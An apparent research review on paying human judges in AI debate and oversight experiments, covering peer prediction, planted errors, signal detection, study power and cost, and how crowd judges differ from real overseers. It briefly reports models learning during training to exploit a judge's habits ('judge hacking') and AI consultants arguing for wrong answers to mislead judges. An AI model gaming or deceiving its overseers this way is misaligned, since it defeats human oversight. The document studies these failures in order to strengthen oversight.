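### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

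Peer-prediction methods also pay judges by comparing their reports, but use formulas designed to reward honest reporting. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed one for tasks with two possible answers. Each judge does several tasks, and the payment for one of them is

β × (A − B).

A is 1 if the judge matches a second judge on that task and 0 otherwise. B is the rate at which the two would match by chance, given how often each gives each answer on other tasks. If the first judge answers "yes" a fraction f of the time and the second a fraction k, then B = fk + (1 − f)(1 − k). The scale β converts the result into dollars.

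Suppose each answer is correct half the time. Two careful judges match on 68% of debates and would match on 50% by chance, so A − B averages 0.18. If one of them skims, the average again falls by 0.06, to 0.12, so β must be $25, but a careful judge now earns an average of only $4.50. If everyone always says "yes", A and B both equal 1 and nobody earns anything.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that honest effort is an equilibrium if β is large enough to compensate judges for the effort, and that no other equilibrium pays more. However, some individual payments are negative. Adding $25 to every payment would prevent these fines but make the scheme much more expensive than paying for simple agreement.

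The proof assumes that a judge who makes no effort learns nothing about the debate. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown object that people can see many things at a glance, such as an essay's length. If all the judges choose the longer argument, their answers match every time. When the longer argument supports each answer equally often, B is still 0.5, so each judge earns an average of $12.50 without reading the debate, compared with $4.50 for careful work.

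They proved more generally that a payment rule can't guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium if it uses only the judges' reports and doesn't depend on knowing the pattern of honest reports in advance. An experimenter can remove some shortcuts by showing each judge the speeches in a different random order or limiting both debaters to the same length, but judges can find others.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

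Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks for a prediction as well as a verdict. Each judge picks an answer and estimates what share of the other judges will pick each one. With equal weight on the two parts, the score for choosing answer k is

ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(z_j / x_j).

x is the actual share of judges choosing an answer, y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and z is this judge's own prediction. The sum is over all answers. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

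Suppose 60% of judges choose A and 40% choose B, but everyone predicted 70% for A and 30% for B. Choosing A scores ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15, and choosing B scores ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. Everyone also loses about 0.02 points because the prediction was wrong. At $10 a point, judges who chose B gain about $2.65 and those who chose A lose about $1.77. The minority can therefore earn more than the majority, which is attractive in a debate where a persuasive falsehood fools most people.

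Honesty is an equilibrium because judges treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so a judge who believes B expects B to be more common than judges predict on average. Prelec's proof requires a very large group with shared background beliefs, and it takes the judges' opinions as given. For judges to make the effort to read as well, the extra score they expect from reading has to outweigh that effort.

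Lazy judges can avoid that penalty if they all pick the first speaker and predict that everyone else will too, because both terms are then zero. With the weights above, the group's scores always add up to zero, so a group of careful judges also averages zero and is worse off because its members spent time reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a later version for small groups has a more serious flaw, because giving the same answer every time earns the maximum payment.

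### What people did when paid by peer prediction

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested an older peer-prediction method on Mechanical Turk. In each round of a game, players privately received M&M's or gummy bears from a house that gave out the two sweets in known proportions, then reported which they had received. In one version, three players played 20 rounds, and each player's pay depended on a randomly chosen other player's report. Two reports of M&M's earned $1.50, two of gummy bears earned $1.20, and mismatches earned 10 or 30 cents. Each player's bonus was their average payment over the rounds.

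Honest players would have averaged 91 cents. In about 46% of games, everyone ended up reporting M&M's regardless of what they had received, and everyone ended up honest in only about 5%. When both kinds of match paid $1.50, players settled on gummy bears in 36% of games. Gao, Mao and colleagues also tried two more complicated rules that made uniform answers unstable or unprofitable. These rules mostly prevented players from settling on one answer, but no game ended with everyone honest.

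Two-thirds of the players who were paid a flat 90 cents a round were honest throughout. They played alone, so payment wasn't the only difference between the groups. The game also made coordination easier than it would be for most debate judges, since players saw summaries of earlier reports and knew that nobody could check their claims. Honesty took no effort, because players only had to look at their sweet. The experiment shows that people can find a profitable shortcut without talking to each other, but it doesn't test whether peer prediction makes anyone read more carefully.

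Other results are more favourable. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under Prelec's method than in a control group. But that survey tested candour about things people already knew, which also differs from making the effort to judge a debate.

An experimenter who can afford some audits may not need peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared two ways of paying for unaudited work, a peer-prediction method and a fixed amount. For every peer-prediction method they examined, making honesty the best outcome for everyone took at least as many audits as it did with fixed pay. Under peer prediction, a judge who starts reading while the rest of the group follows a shortcut loses the payments for agreement, so the audits have to make up for that loss as well as the reading time.

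Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, call checking very wasteful at the scale needed. Part of the disagreement is that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown economise only on the number of audits and treat rewards as free, as marks or points would be. In a debate experiment that pays cash, fewer audits mean larger and riskier payments.

### When almost every answer is right

An experimenter can arrange for each side of a debate to be right half the time, but an overseer who checks a capable AI system may find that nearly all its answers are correct. Suppose 1% are wrong. An overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, while one who checks carefully might be right 95% of the time, on good and bad answers alike. With a $15 accuracy bonus for each correct judgement, approving everything earns an average of $14.85 per answer and careful checking earns $14.25, so the bonus penalises the careful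 overseer even before counting the time spent checking.

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, analyse this problem for blockchains, shared records whose users check one another's entries. If checking prevents cheating, the checkers have nothing to catch and stop looking, which makes cheating profitable again. They prove that no payment rule can keep both sides honest when checking takes effort, honest work always passes, and checkers can only report "success" or "fail".

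Paying judges for agreeing with each other doesn't solve the problem either. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, two judges who are each 95% accurate earn an average score of 0.405 when half the answers are wrong, but only 0.016 when 1% are wrong. The experimenter would have to make β about 25 times larger to pay them the same amount in both cases.

One repair is a larger reward for catching a fault. Suppose a correct approval earns $1, a false alarm costs $1, a missed fault earns nothing and a caught fault earns F. Careful checking again takes $1.50 worth of time. Compared with approving everything, it pays when

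0.01 × 0.95 × F ≥ 0.099 + 1.50.

The 0.099 is what the careful overseer loses through false alarms, both in charges and in missed approval payments. F therefore has to be at least $168. At $170, the average results per answer are:

| Strategy | Pay | Pay minus time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Flag everything | $0.71 | $0.71 |
| Check carefully | $2.51 | $1.01 |

The charge for false alarms is essential. Without it, someone who flagged everything would earn $1.70 per answer without reading.

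The experimenter doesn't have to know which approvals were correct, because paying $1 for every approval, correct or not, changes these figures by at most a cent. An expert only has to examine the flagged answers, about 6 in every 100, of which 5 would be false alarms.

The main difficulty is that most overseers would never receive the reward. Someone who carefully checks 20 answers has only a 17% chance of catching a fault. And if the AI improves until 0.1% of its answers are wrong, the reward has to rise to about $1,700.

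*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) tested larger rewards for rare targets with Prolific participants who searched images for any of three targets. When rarer targets earned more points towards a lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. They still did worse on rare targets than on common ones. One earlier study found that rewards restored detection of rare targets, but two others found contradictory results.

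### Planting errors

The experimenter can also make errors less rare by planting some. If planted errors bring the share of wrong answers to 20%, a judge who approves everything is right only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for one who checks carefully. With that 15-point difference, a plain accuracy bonus of just over $10 is enough to pay for the time spent checking. But if 1% of the real answers are wrong, reaching 20% takes about 24 planted errors for every 100 real answers, which adds nearly a quarter to the work.

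Combining the two repairs requires fewer planted errors. With 10 planted errors for every 100 real answers, 10% of what the overseer sees is wrong, and the reward for catching a fault falls from $168 to about $17. The reward also doesn't have to rise much as the AI improves, because there are always planted errors to find.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses planted items to pay people who check long computations. There are two types of item, and the checker must identify the type, not just report that something looks unusual. A debate experimenter could similarly pay for a planted error only if the judge points out the altered quotation, which would make flagging everything unprofitable.

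Airports have planted images of guns or bombs in X-rays of passengers' bags for years, and many countries require a system that does this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. The students received course credit with no bonus for accuracy, so planted items can help even without payment. They help partly because people miss more targets when they expect few (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, 2025).

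The benefit was narrow, though. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the planted trials. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily at shapes resembling that letter but didn't inspect more of the display. If every planted error in a debate is an altered quotation, judges may get better at spotting altered quotations but not at noticing when events are in the wrong order.

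Judges may also learn to recognise planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that some threats inserted into baggage X-rays look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenes. A judge who can tell planted errors from real ones can collect every reward for catching planted errors while approving everything else. Planting real mistakes that audits have caught would make the two harder to tell apart.

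Planted errors can also distort stated confidence and increase false alarms. If 10% of the answers an overseer sees are wrong, about 68% of the answers they flag contain a fault. Among the real answers, only 1% of which are wrong, 16% of flagged answers contain a fault. An overseer who learns from feedback on the whole mixture will be far too confident when flagging a real answer, and may start to flag doubtful answers they would otherwise have approved. Anyone who uses these judgments to train an AI system should first remove the planted items, then adjust the stated probabilities to the real error rate, which they can estimate from audits.

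## Testing whether a payment scheme works

The bonuses, audits and planted errors described so far should work if judges respond to money as the effort condition predicts. Testing whether they do requires an experiment that varies only the pay.

Comparing published debate studies can't show whether a payment scheme works. Khan and colleagues' judges were right in 88% of debates. Liu and colleagues' judges, who earned about half as much an hour plus a small bonus, were right 52% of the time. But the two teams also used different questions and debaters, and only Khan's team had screened its judges. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time without a bonus, but they saw the correct answer after every debate and could ask for more rounds. Any of these differences could have affected accuracy more than pay did.

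Pay can differ between formats within one study. Carro and colleagues adjusted pay to reflect how long the tasks turned out to take and to get people to arrive on time for group sessions. The table shows how much judges' accuracy changed after they read the arguments but before any discussion.

| What judges did | Average pay per hour | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | £11.48 | −2.5 points |
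| Debate, judging alone | £16.93 | +16.3 points |
| Debate, followed by discussion with other people | £17.50 | +11.0 points |
| Debate, followed by discussion with AI models | £10.40 | +3.8 points |

Consultancy judges earned about a third less per hour than people who judged debates alone, so low pay could explain part of consultancy's poor result. Among the three debate groups, the two with higher pay also improved more. These were separate experiments, so the difference may not be due to pay, and even the gap between 16.3 and 3.8 points could be chance. Effort can also affect hourly pay, because people who hurry through work with a fixed fee earn more per hour.

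### The nearest things to a randomised study

A brief search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no study that randomly assigned judges of multi-round debates to different payments, though one may exist. Such experiments are also rare in neighbouring research. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. Bonuses appeared in 52, but only 12 discussed the payments' possible effects, and few deliberately varied the payments. Those few had mixed results. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, and another found that the amount at stake did not affect their trust in it.

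Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) came closest to the missing experiment in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 Prolific participants four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants questioned a chatbot, then stated a probability for each of two answers. A random half first read the chatbot's argument for each side, which amounts to a one-round debate without rebuttals. Separately, the researchers told a random half about a possible £6 bonus on top of the basic pay of £18.16. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy and made no difference to calibration.

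This was a weak test of an accuracy bonus, because the £6 bonus didn't depend on correct verdicts. Participants would earn it only if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the chatbot became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on 72 other questions. They had to wait a month or two to find out whether they had earned it, and nobody had. Each half of the sample gave 384 answers, enough to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points but not one of 5.

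In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. They recruited the freelancers in two waves and offered only the second wave a bonus of $15 per correct answer, the same amount that repaid five more minutes of reading in the earlier example. Second-wave participants could research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did. Accuracy was 74% in both waves among people without extra help. Among people who received AI-written research suggestions, it was 72% in the first wave and 75% in the second.

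Participants were not randomly assigned to waves, and the researchers changed the instructions along with the pay. All participants also saw an AI's answer that was right 75% of the time, so they could match that accuracy by always agreeing with it, whatever the bonus.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tied a bonus more directly to correct judgments. They paid Prolific workers by the hour to check whether AI-written sentences were true, and offered some of them double pay for getting at least 80% right. The comparison covered 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. The bonus slowed people who worked without AI help, but their accuracy was 68.9% with it and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8.

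The bonus group did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%). The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and this was one of several comparisons. The groups with and without the bonus came from separate parts of the same pool and worked at the same time, so the comparison is fairly clean. The researchers also had some workers read two opposing AI arguments, but did not try a bonus with this short debate.

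*ChatBench* (2025) offers slightly more encouraging evidence from two pilots in which people answered maths questions alone or with a chatbot. Only the second pilot offered accuracy bonuses. Average accuracy was higher with bonuses in 19 of 27 comparisons, and conversations were slightly longer. But the pilots ran one after the other, as did the two payment schemes in Parrish and colleagues' debate study, so something besides the pay may have changed.

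### A design that isolates pay

To test the effect of bonuses, an experimenter could pay every judge $4.50 per debate for about 15 minutes' work and randomly assign each judge a bonus of nothing, 50 cents or $15 for a correct verdict. The small bonus matches Liu and colleagues', and the large one is big enough, in theory, to pay for careful reading. Each judge should keep the same bonus throughout, because people may work less hard after a bonus cut.

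Each judge would read some transcripts of about 600 words and some of about 2,000, in random order. A bonus may matter more for long transcripts, where a judge has more to skip. If the experimenter also wants to know whether pay changes debate's advantage over consultancy, each judge can judge some debates and some consultancies at the same rate of pay.

The payment groups should judge the same set of transcripts. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, answers varied much more between questions than between participants, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a logarithmic scale. If one group got easier questions, the experimenter could mistake this for an effect of the bonus. The set should be large, since results from only 20 debates might not generalize to others.

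A $15 bonus also makes the job much better paid, and judges might read carefully because they feel well treated. A fourth group paid a flat $16.50 per debate would separate the effect of higher pay from that of the incentive, since judges with the $15 bonus earn the same amount on average at 80% accuracy. The image-classification experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a similar precaution. Its 180 participants could follow an AI's advice or solve each problem themselves, and the researchers set one bonus so that both strategies would pay the same on average.

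The experimenter should record these outcomes:

| Outcome | How to record it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time per page | Log the time while the page is in view | Judges can leave a page open |
| Quotes opened | Hide each quotation until the judge clicks on it | Judges can click without reading |
| Questions asked | Count them in interactive debates | More questions may mean more confusion |
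| Accuracy | Compare verdicts with the answer key | The key contains some mistakes |
| Abstention | Ask for a verdict, then ask whether the judge would rather pass the case on | Pay can change willingness to answer |
| Confidence | Ask for a probability and calculate a Brier score | Judges may not take unpaid ratings seriously |

Accuracy should be the main outcome, and the experimenter should commit to this before collecting data. The first three rows only help explain why accuracy did or didn't change.

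Abstentions can distort a comparison between payment schemes. A judge on flat pay who abstains saves time and loses no money, but one with a $15 bonus gives up at least a 50% chance of $15. The bonus would reduce abstentions even if it didn't make judges any better informed. The experimenter can avoid this problem by asking every judge for a verdict before allowing abstentions, and then comparing accuracy on the full set of debates.

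### Better judgment or more suspicion

A bonus can change which mistakes judges make without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, measures these two effects separately.

Suppose judges approve or flag an AI's answers. Let H be the share of wrong answers they flag and F the share of right answers they flag. Sensitivity, or the ability to tell the two apart, is

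d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and the response threshold is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The higher the threshold, the less readily judges flag answers.

In this invented case, each group of judges sees 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones:

| | Flat pay | Reward for catching faults | Accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
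| Wrong answers flagged | 60 | 75 | 68 |
| Right answers flagged | 20 | 34 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Threshold, c | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.28 |

Judges catch the most faults when they are rewarded for catching them, but only because they flag more material overall, whether or not it is faulty. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell faulty material from sound material, is the same as under flat pay. With the accuracy bonus, judges catch fewer faults but have higher sensitivity.

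Raw accuracy is a fair measure here because half the answers are wrong. If only 10% were wrong, accuracy would be 78% with flat pay, 67% with the reward for catching faults and 83% with the accuracy bonus. The reward for catching faults would then seem to make judges worse, although they could tell right answers from wrong ones just as well as before.

*When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong post about AI judges, raises the same concern about comparing formats. Consultancy can make a judge more likely to agree with the adviser, so accuracy alone may not show which kind of mistake is becoming more common.

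An ordinary debate has no answer to approve or flag, but the experimenter can treat "the first speaker is right" as the thing to detect. Liu and colleagues' judges chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong. Their sensitivity was therefore only 0.10, and their threshold of −0.28 shows a clear lean towards the first speaker, although differences between the stories may have affected both figures.

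Twenty verdicts are too few to calculate a reliable sensitivity for each judge. A judge who flags every wrong answer has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. A better method is to fit one statistical model to all the verdicts, allowing for differences between judges and between questions, and use it to estimate how each payment changes sensitivity and threshold.

### How many judgments the test needs

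Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracy rates without and with the bonus. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% takes about 1,090 judgments per group, while detecting a rise to 85% takes only about 250.

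Judgments from the same person aren't independent, because a careful judge tends to be careful every time. If each judge makes m judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, the experimenter has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 judgments per judge and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1.95, so the numbers nearly double.

| Accuracy without and with the bonus | Independent judgments per group | Judgments per group at 20 per judge | Judges per group |
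|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 85% | 250 | 480 | 25 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 | 2,130 | 107 |
| 88% and 91% | 1,640 | 3,190 | 160 |

The last row shows the most a bonus could achieve by preventing inattention among Khan and colleagues' vetted judges. That study had 21 judges, far too few to split into payment groups. Liu and colleagues had only about 80 people per manipulation style, so even estimated effects of 7 to 11 points weren't significant.

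The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but Recchia and colleagues' second study offers a rough check. Ten people answered its 48 questions without AI help, and the standard deviation of their scores was 12 percentage points, about twice what chance alone would produce. This implies a correlation of about 0.05. The scores of people who saw the AI's answers varied no more than expected by chance, perhaps because they mostly agreed with the same AI. Ten people are too few for a firm estimate, so the experimenter should check the correlation in a pilot.

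These numbers are for comparing one bonus with flat pay. Testing both bonuses takes about 21% more judgments, because two comparisons give two chances of a false positive and so need a stricter significance level. Testing whether the bonus helps more with long transcripts is also harder. With 107 judges per group, the experimenter could detect a bonus effect that was about 7 points larger for long transcripts than for short ones, but would probably miss a smaller difference.

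For a complicated design, simulation is a safer way to estimate statistical power than a formula. The experimenter generates thousands of imaginary data sets with a known effect and counts how often the planned analysis detects it. Recchia and colleagues did this for their second study and estimated that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8 points.

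### What it would cost

The table gives the cost of 107 judges per group, each judging 20 debates, excluding platform fees and transcript production. The assumed accuracy is 80% with the $15 bonus and 75% with the 50-cent bonus.

| Payment | Average pay per debate | Cost of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $4.50 | $4.50 | $9,630 |
| $4.50 plus 50-cent bonus | $4.88 | $10,430 |
| $4.50 plus $15 bonus | $16.50 | $35,310 |
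| Flat $16.50 | $16.50 | $35,310 |

The first three groups cost about $55,400 and all four cost about $90,700. Most of the money goes to the well-paid groups. Replacing the $15 bonus with the $51 prize for getting at least eight of ten verdicts right, and lowering the fourth group's flat pay to match, would cut the cost of all four to about $54,000.

Hiring more judges for fewer debates each also saves money. With five debates per judge instead of 20, the multiplier falls from 1.95 to 1.2. Each group then needs 262 judges but only 1,310 judgments, and the three-group version costs about $33,900. However, each extra judge has to learn the task, and five debates give judges little time to discover that careful reading earns them more money.

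A sensible first step would be a smaller test with hurried crowd judges, who have the most room to improve. If the test only needs to detect a 10-point gain, it takes 25 judges per group and costs about $13,300 for three groups. Before running it, researchers could use Ho and colleagues' check of whether slower workers do better at fixed pay.

### Signs of a failed test

Judges who don't understand the bonus can't respond to it. The experimenter should ask them before the first debate how much they would earn for a right verdict and for a wrong one, as Recchia and colleagues did with their £6 bonus. Only 5 of the 97 studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discussed how researchers explained the payments. In one of those studies, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone. Workers who have been deceived this way may not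 believe the next bonus offer.

If judges understand the bonus but spend no more time reading, the bonus is probably too small, or they were already reading as carefully as they could. If they spend longer without reaching better verdicts, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did, raising the bonus is unlikely to work, and the experimenter should check the transcripts for missing evidence. A test can also fail because the debates are too hard for careful reading to make a difference, which may be the case when accuracy is close to 50%, as in Liu and colleagues' study.

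Unequal dropout is harder to repair. Over the course of 20 debates, bored judges on flat pay may quit while equally bored judges with a $15 bonus stay. The groups then contain different kinds of judges, as they can when judges are excluded after the debate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice on used cars, gives a useful example of how to report lost participants. It lists 12 people who failed the comprehension check twice, 3 who didn't finish, and 240 who remained, 60 in each of four groups. An experimenter testing pay should publish the same counts for each payment group, and analyse the verdicts of people who quit along with everyone else's.

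A bonus may still help even if a test finds no significant effect. With 107 judges per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, so a measured gain of zero would rule out only improvements larger than that.

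## Whether paid judges behave like real overseers

An experiment on bonuses measures how crowd workers respond to money. Its result may not apply to AI supervision if those workers differ much from overseers, the people whose judgments help train, approve or correct AI systems outside experiments.

Some overseers are contract annotators who rate models' answers. OpenAI hired about 40 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022). Those annotators had passed a screening test, yet they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. AI companies also rely on their own staff, who read test results and decide whether a model is fit to release, and on outside experts such as doctors and mathematicians. Government officials also test models or enforce rules about them.

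Nearly all real overseers are paid for the work, and some come from the same platforms as crowd judges. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends $12. Its recruitment page for specialists, *Help shape the future of AI*, offers rates from $50 an hour for work that includes training language models. It is therefore more useful to compare the two groups' motivations than whether they are paid. A crowd judge wants the fee, perhaps a bonus, and a clean approval record. An employee at an AI company gets the same salary whatever the verdict, but may care about promotion, colleagues' respect or the harm a bad model could do.

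The table gives typical conditions, and individual jobs vary widely.

| | Crowd judge | Contract annotator | Laboratory staff | Outside expert | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal cost of a mistake | A bonus or a rejected task | The contract | Standing at work | Professional reputation | Public criticism |
| Expertise | Little | Some training | AI systems | One field, in depth | Varies |
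| Who asks for reasons | Often nobody | Quality checkers | Managers and colleagues | The client | Superiors, courts, the press |
| Feedback | Sometimes immediate | Occasional audits | When a failure comes to light | Seldom | Late, if ever |
| Workload | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months | One duty among several | A few hard cases | A few large cases |
| Share of answers that are wrong | Usually half | Falls as models improve | Low for serious faults | Varies | Low for serious faults |
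| AI trained on their judgments | Seldom | Yes | Sometimes | Often | Seldom |

The bottom row matters because a model can learn to exploit a judge's habits during training. If annotators tend to trust long answers, a model trained on their ratings learns to write long answers, whether or not they are true. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking, and cite experiments in which training through debate raised accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. The debaters in their own study were ordinary models following instructions, so the human judges never faced a debater trained on their judgments.

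### Scientific discoveries and 92 strangers

For a study published in 2026, Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people on Prolific and kept 507 across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, each judge read one debate about a development such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules or supersonic aircraft. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or dropped its research because such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn.

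Before the debate, 41.3% of the 92 judges chose the right answer, and afterwards 57.6% did. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Judges who started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft, improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4% correct. In consultancy, the accuracy of 80 judges fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

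The consultancy judges earned about a third less per hour, so the two groups differed in pay as well as format. The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive than the improvement. With 92 judges, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so the judges may have ended up no better than guessing. The final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Debate corrected many false beliefs, but a company could not rely on one such judge to approve an answer.

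Carro and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits from these results. They removed people who failed an attention check after the debate or finished very quickly, and sometimes removed others at random to balance the two belief groups. An AI company can also discard hurried judgments, but only if it notices them before acting on them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* chose judges for their strong views. The researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific about COVID-19, shortlisted 158 and selected 68. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

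The paper's compensation section gives a rate of about $16 an hour for the survey but none for the judging. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes. The judges averaged 6.6 consultancies each, and the 51 whom the researchers kept for debates averaged 8.8 more. They could question the AI systems, which were copies of GPT-4o, and had to write at least 50 characters in each round.

| Judges' views | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
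|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper emphasises that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for the other group. But debate improved both groups by about 7 points, and they differed in how they responded to the single adviser in consultancy.

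When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept their answer 39.5% of the time and sceptical judges 60.9%. When judges started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, mainstream judges switched 77.5% of the time and sceptical judges 72.1%. Sceptical judges were better at resisting bad advice and almost as willing to accept good advice. Each group had only 34 people, who each judged several claims, so this difference is less certain than it would be if every session had a different judge.

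If the difference is real, an overseer's attitude to AI could matter as much as their pay. Someone who works with a model every day and usually finds it right may defer to it as the mainstream judges did. Selecting conscientious people might not prevent this.

The Brier score for the judges' stated confidence followed a similar pattern, improving from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsening from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges of claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects, so its advantage isn't confined to claims about the pandemic.

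### Code judges who could not program

A debater who has read a story that the judge hasn't seen has more information than the judge, but not more skill. A team at New York University tried to create a gap in skill by asking people who could not program to judge debates about code. The five judges, hired through Pareto, had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues, so they were unusually experienced. The team did not report the judges' pay.

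Judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the correct one. They could use a search engine. In each of two pilots, every judge did two debates and two consultancies, which gave only ten sessions per format.

The judges did so well with a single consultant that the team concluded the experiment wasn't valid. The AI consultants were too poor at defending wrong answers. In one case, the consultant had to argue that a function that counted sentences beginning with "I" would return 1 for "Hello world". It appealed to the function's abstract and metaphorical logic, but the judge wasn't fooled.

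In the second pilot, which used harder functions, a judge accepted a consultant's answer partly because the consultant gave the same list of values however the judge phrased the question. The answer was correct, but the list wrongly gave infinity where the code produces a 4. The judge had rewarded consistency, which a capable liar could maintain just as easily.

The judges visited an average of less than one website per session, although they had a search engine for checking claims. This shows that experienced judges can neglect a tool that would help them. The pilots provide little evidence about how well programmers would supervise a coding model, because a professional reviewing code could run it. Current models would also be harder to catch than the ones the team used in 2024.

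### When accountability helps

Overseers usually have to answer to someone, which might make them more careful than crowd judges. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to others. They concluded that accountability produces careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and take an interest in how the person reached the judgment. It also helps if the person doesn't know what the audience thinks.

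People who must justify their judgments to an audience tend to adopt the audience's view if they know it beforehand. If they learn about the audience only after making up their minds, they look for ways to defend their decision. Accountability can also reduce accuracy, because people may give weight to irrelevant details to avoid seeming careless.

In a task similar to debate judging, Tetlock had people read evidence from a murder case and assess the defendant's guilt (*Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, 1983). Those who didn't expect to explain themselves gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling people before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their view removed this bias, but telling them afterwards did not. Telling debate judges the same thing before the opening speeches might similarly help those who favour the first speaker,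 as Liu and colleagues' judges did.

Real oversight often fails to meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. An employee who reviews a model shortly before its planned release knows which verdict the managers want. An annotator whose supervisor prefers cautious answers can learn to rate them highly. An official who expects blame for approving a dangerous model but not for delaying a safe one may flag too much. These people are more accountable than a crowd judge, but they also have more reason to give an answer that pleases someone else.

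The review also found that holding people accountable for their reasoning tends to work better than holding them accountable for results. This is a reason to doubt accuracy bonuses, which depend only on results. But a longer experiment found the reverse. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Both groups did better than forecasters accountable for neither.

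Feedback probably explains the difference. Forecasters eventually find out what happened and can learn from it, whereas many participants in the older experiments made a single judgment. Annotators who are regularly audited also get feedback, but an official who approves one model a year may never learn whether the decision was right. For that official, having to explain the reasoning to a well-informed colleague is probably the better safeguard.

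### People miss what they rarely see

Overseers of a capable AI system see far fewer wrong answers than most debate judges do. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, tested how rarity affects detection by asking people to look for tools in simulated images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

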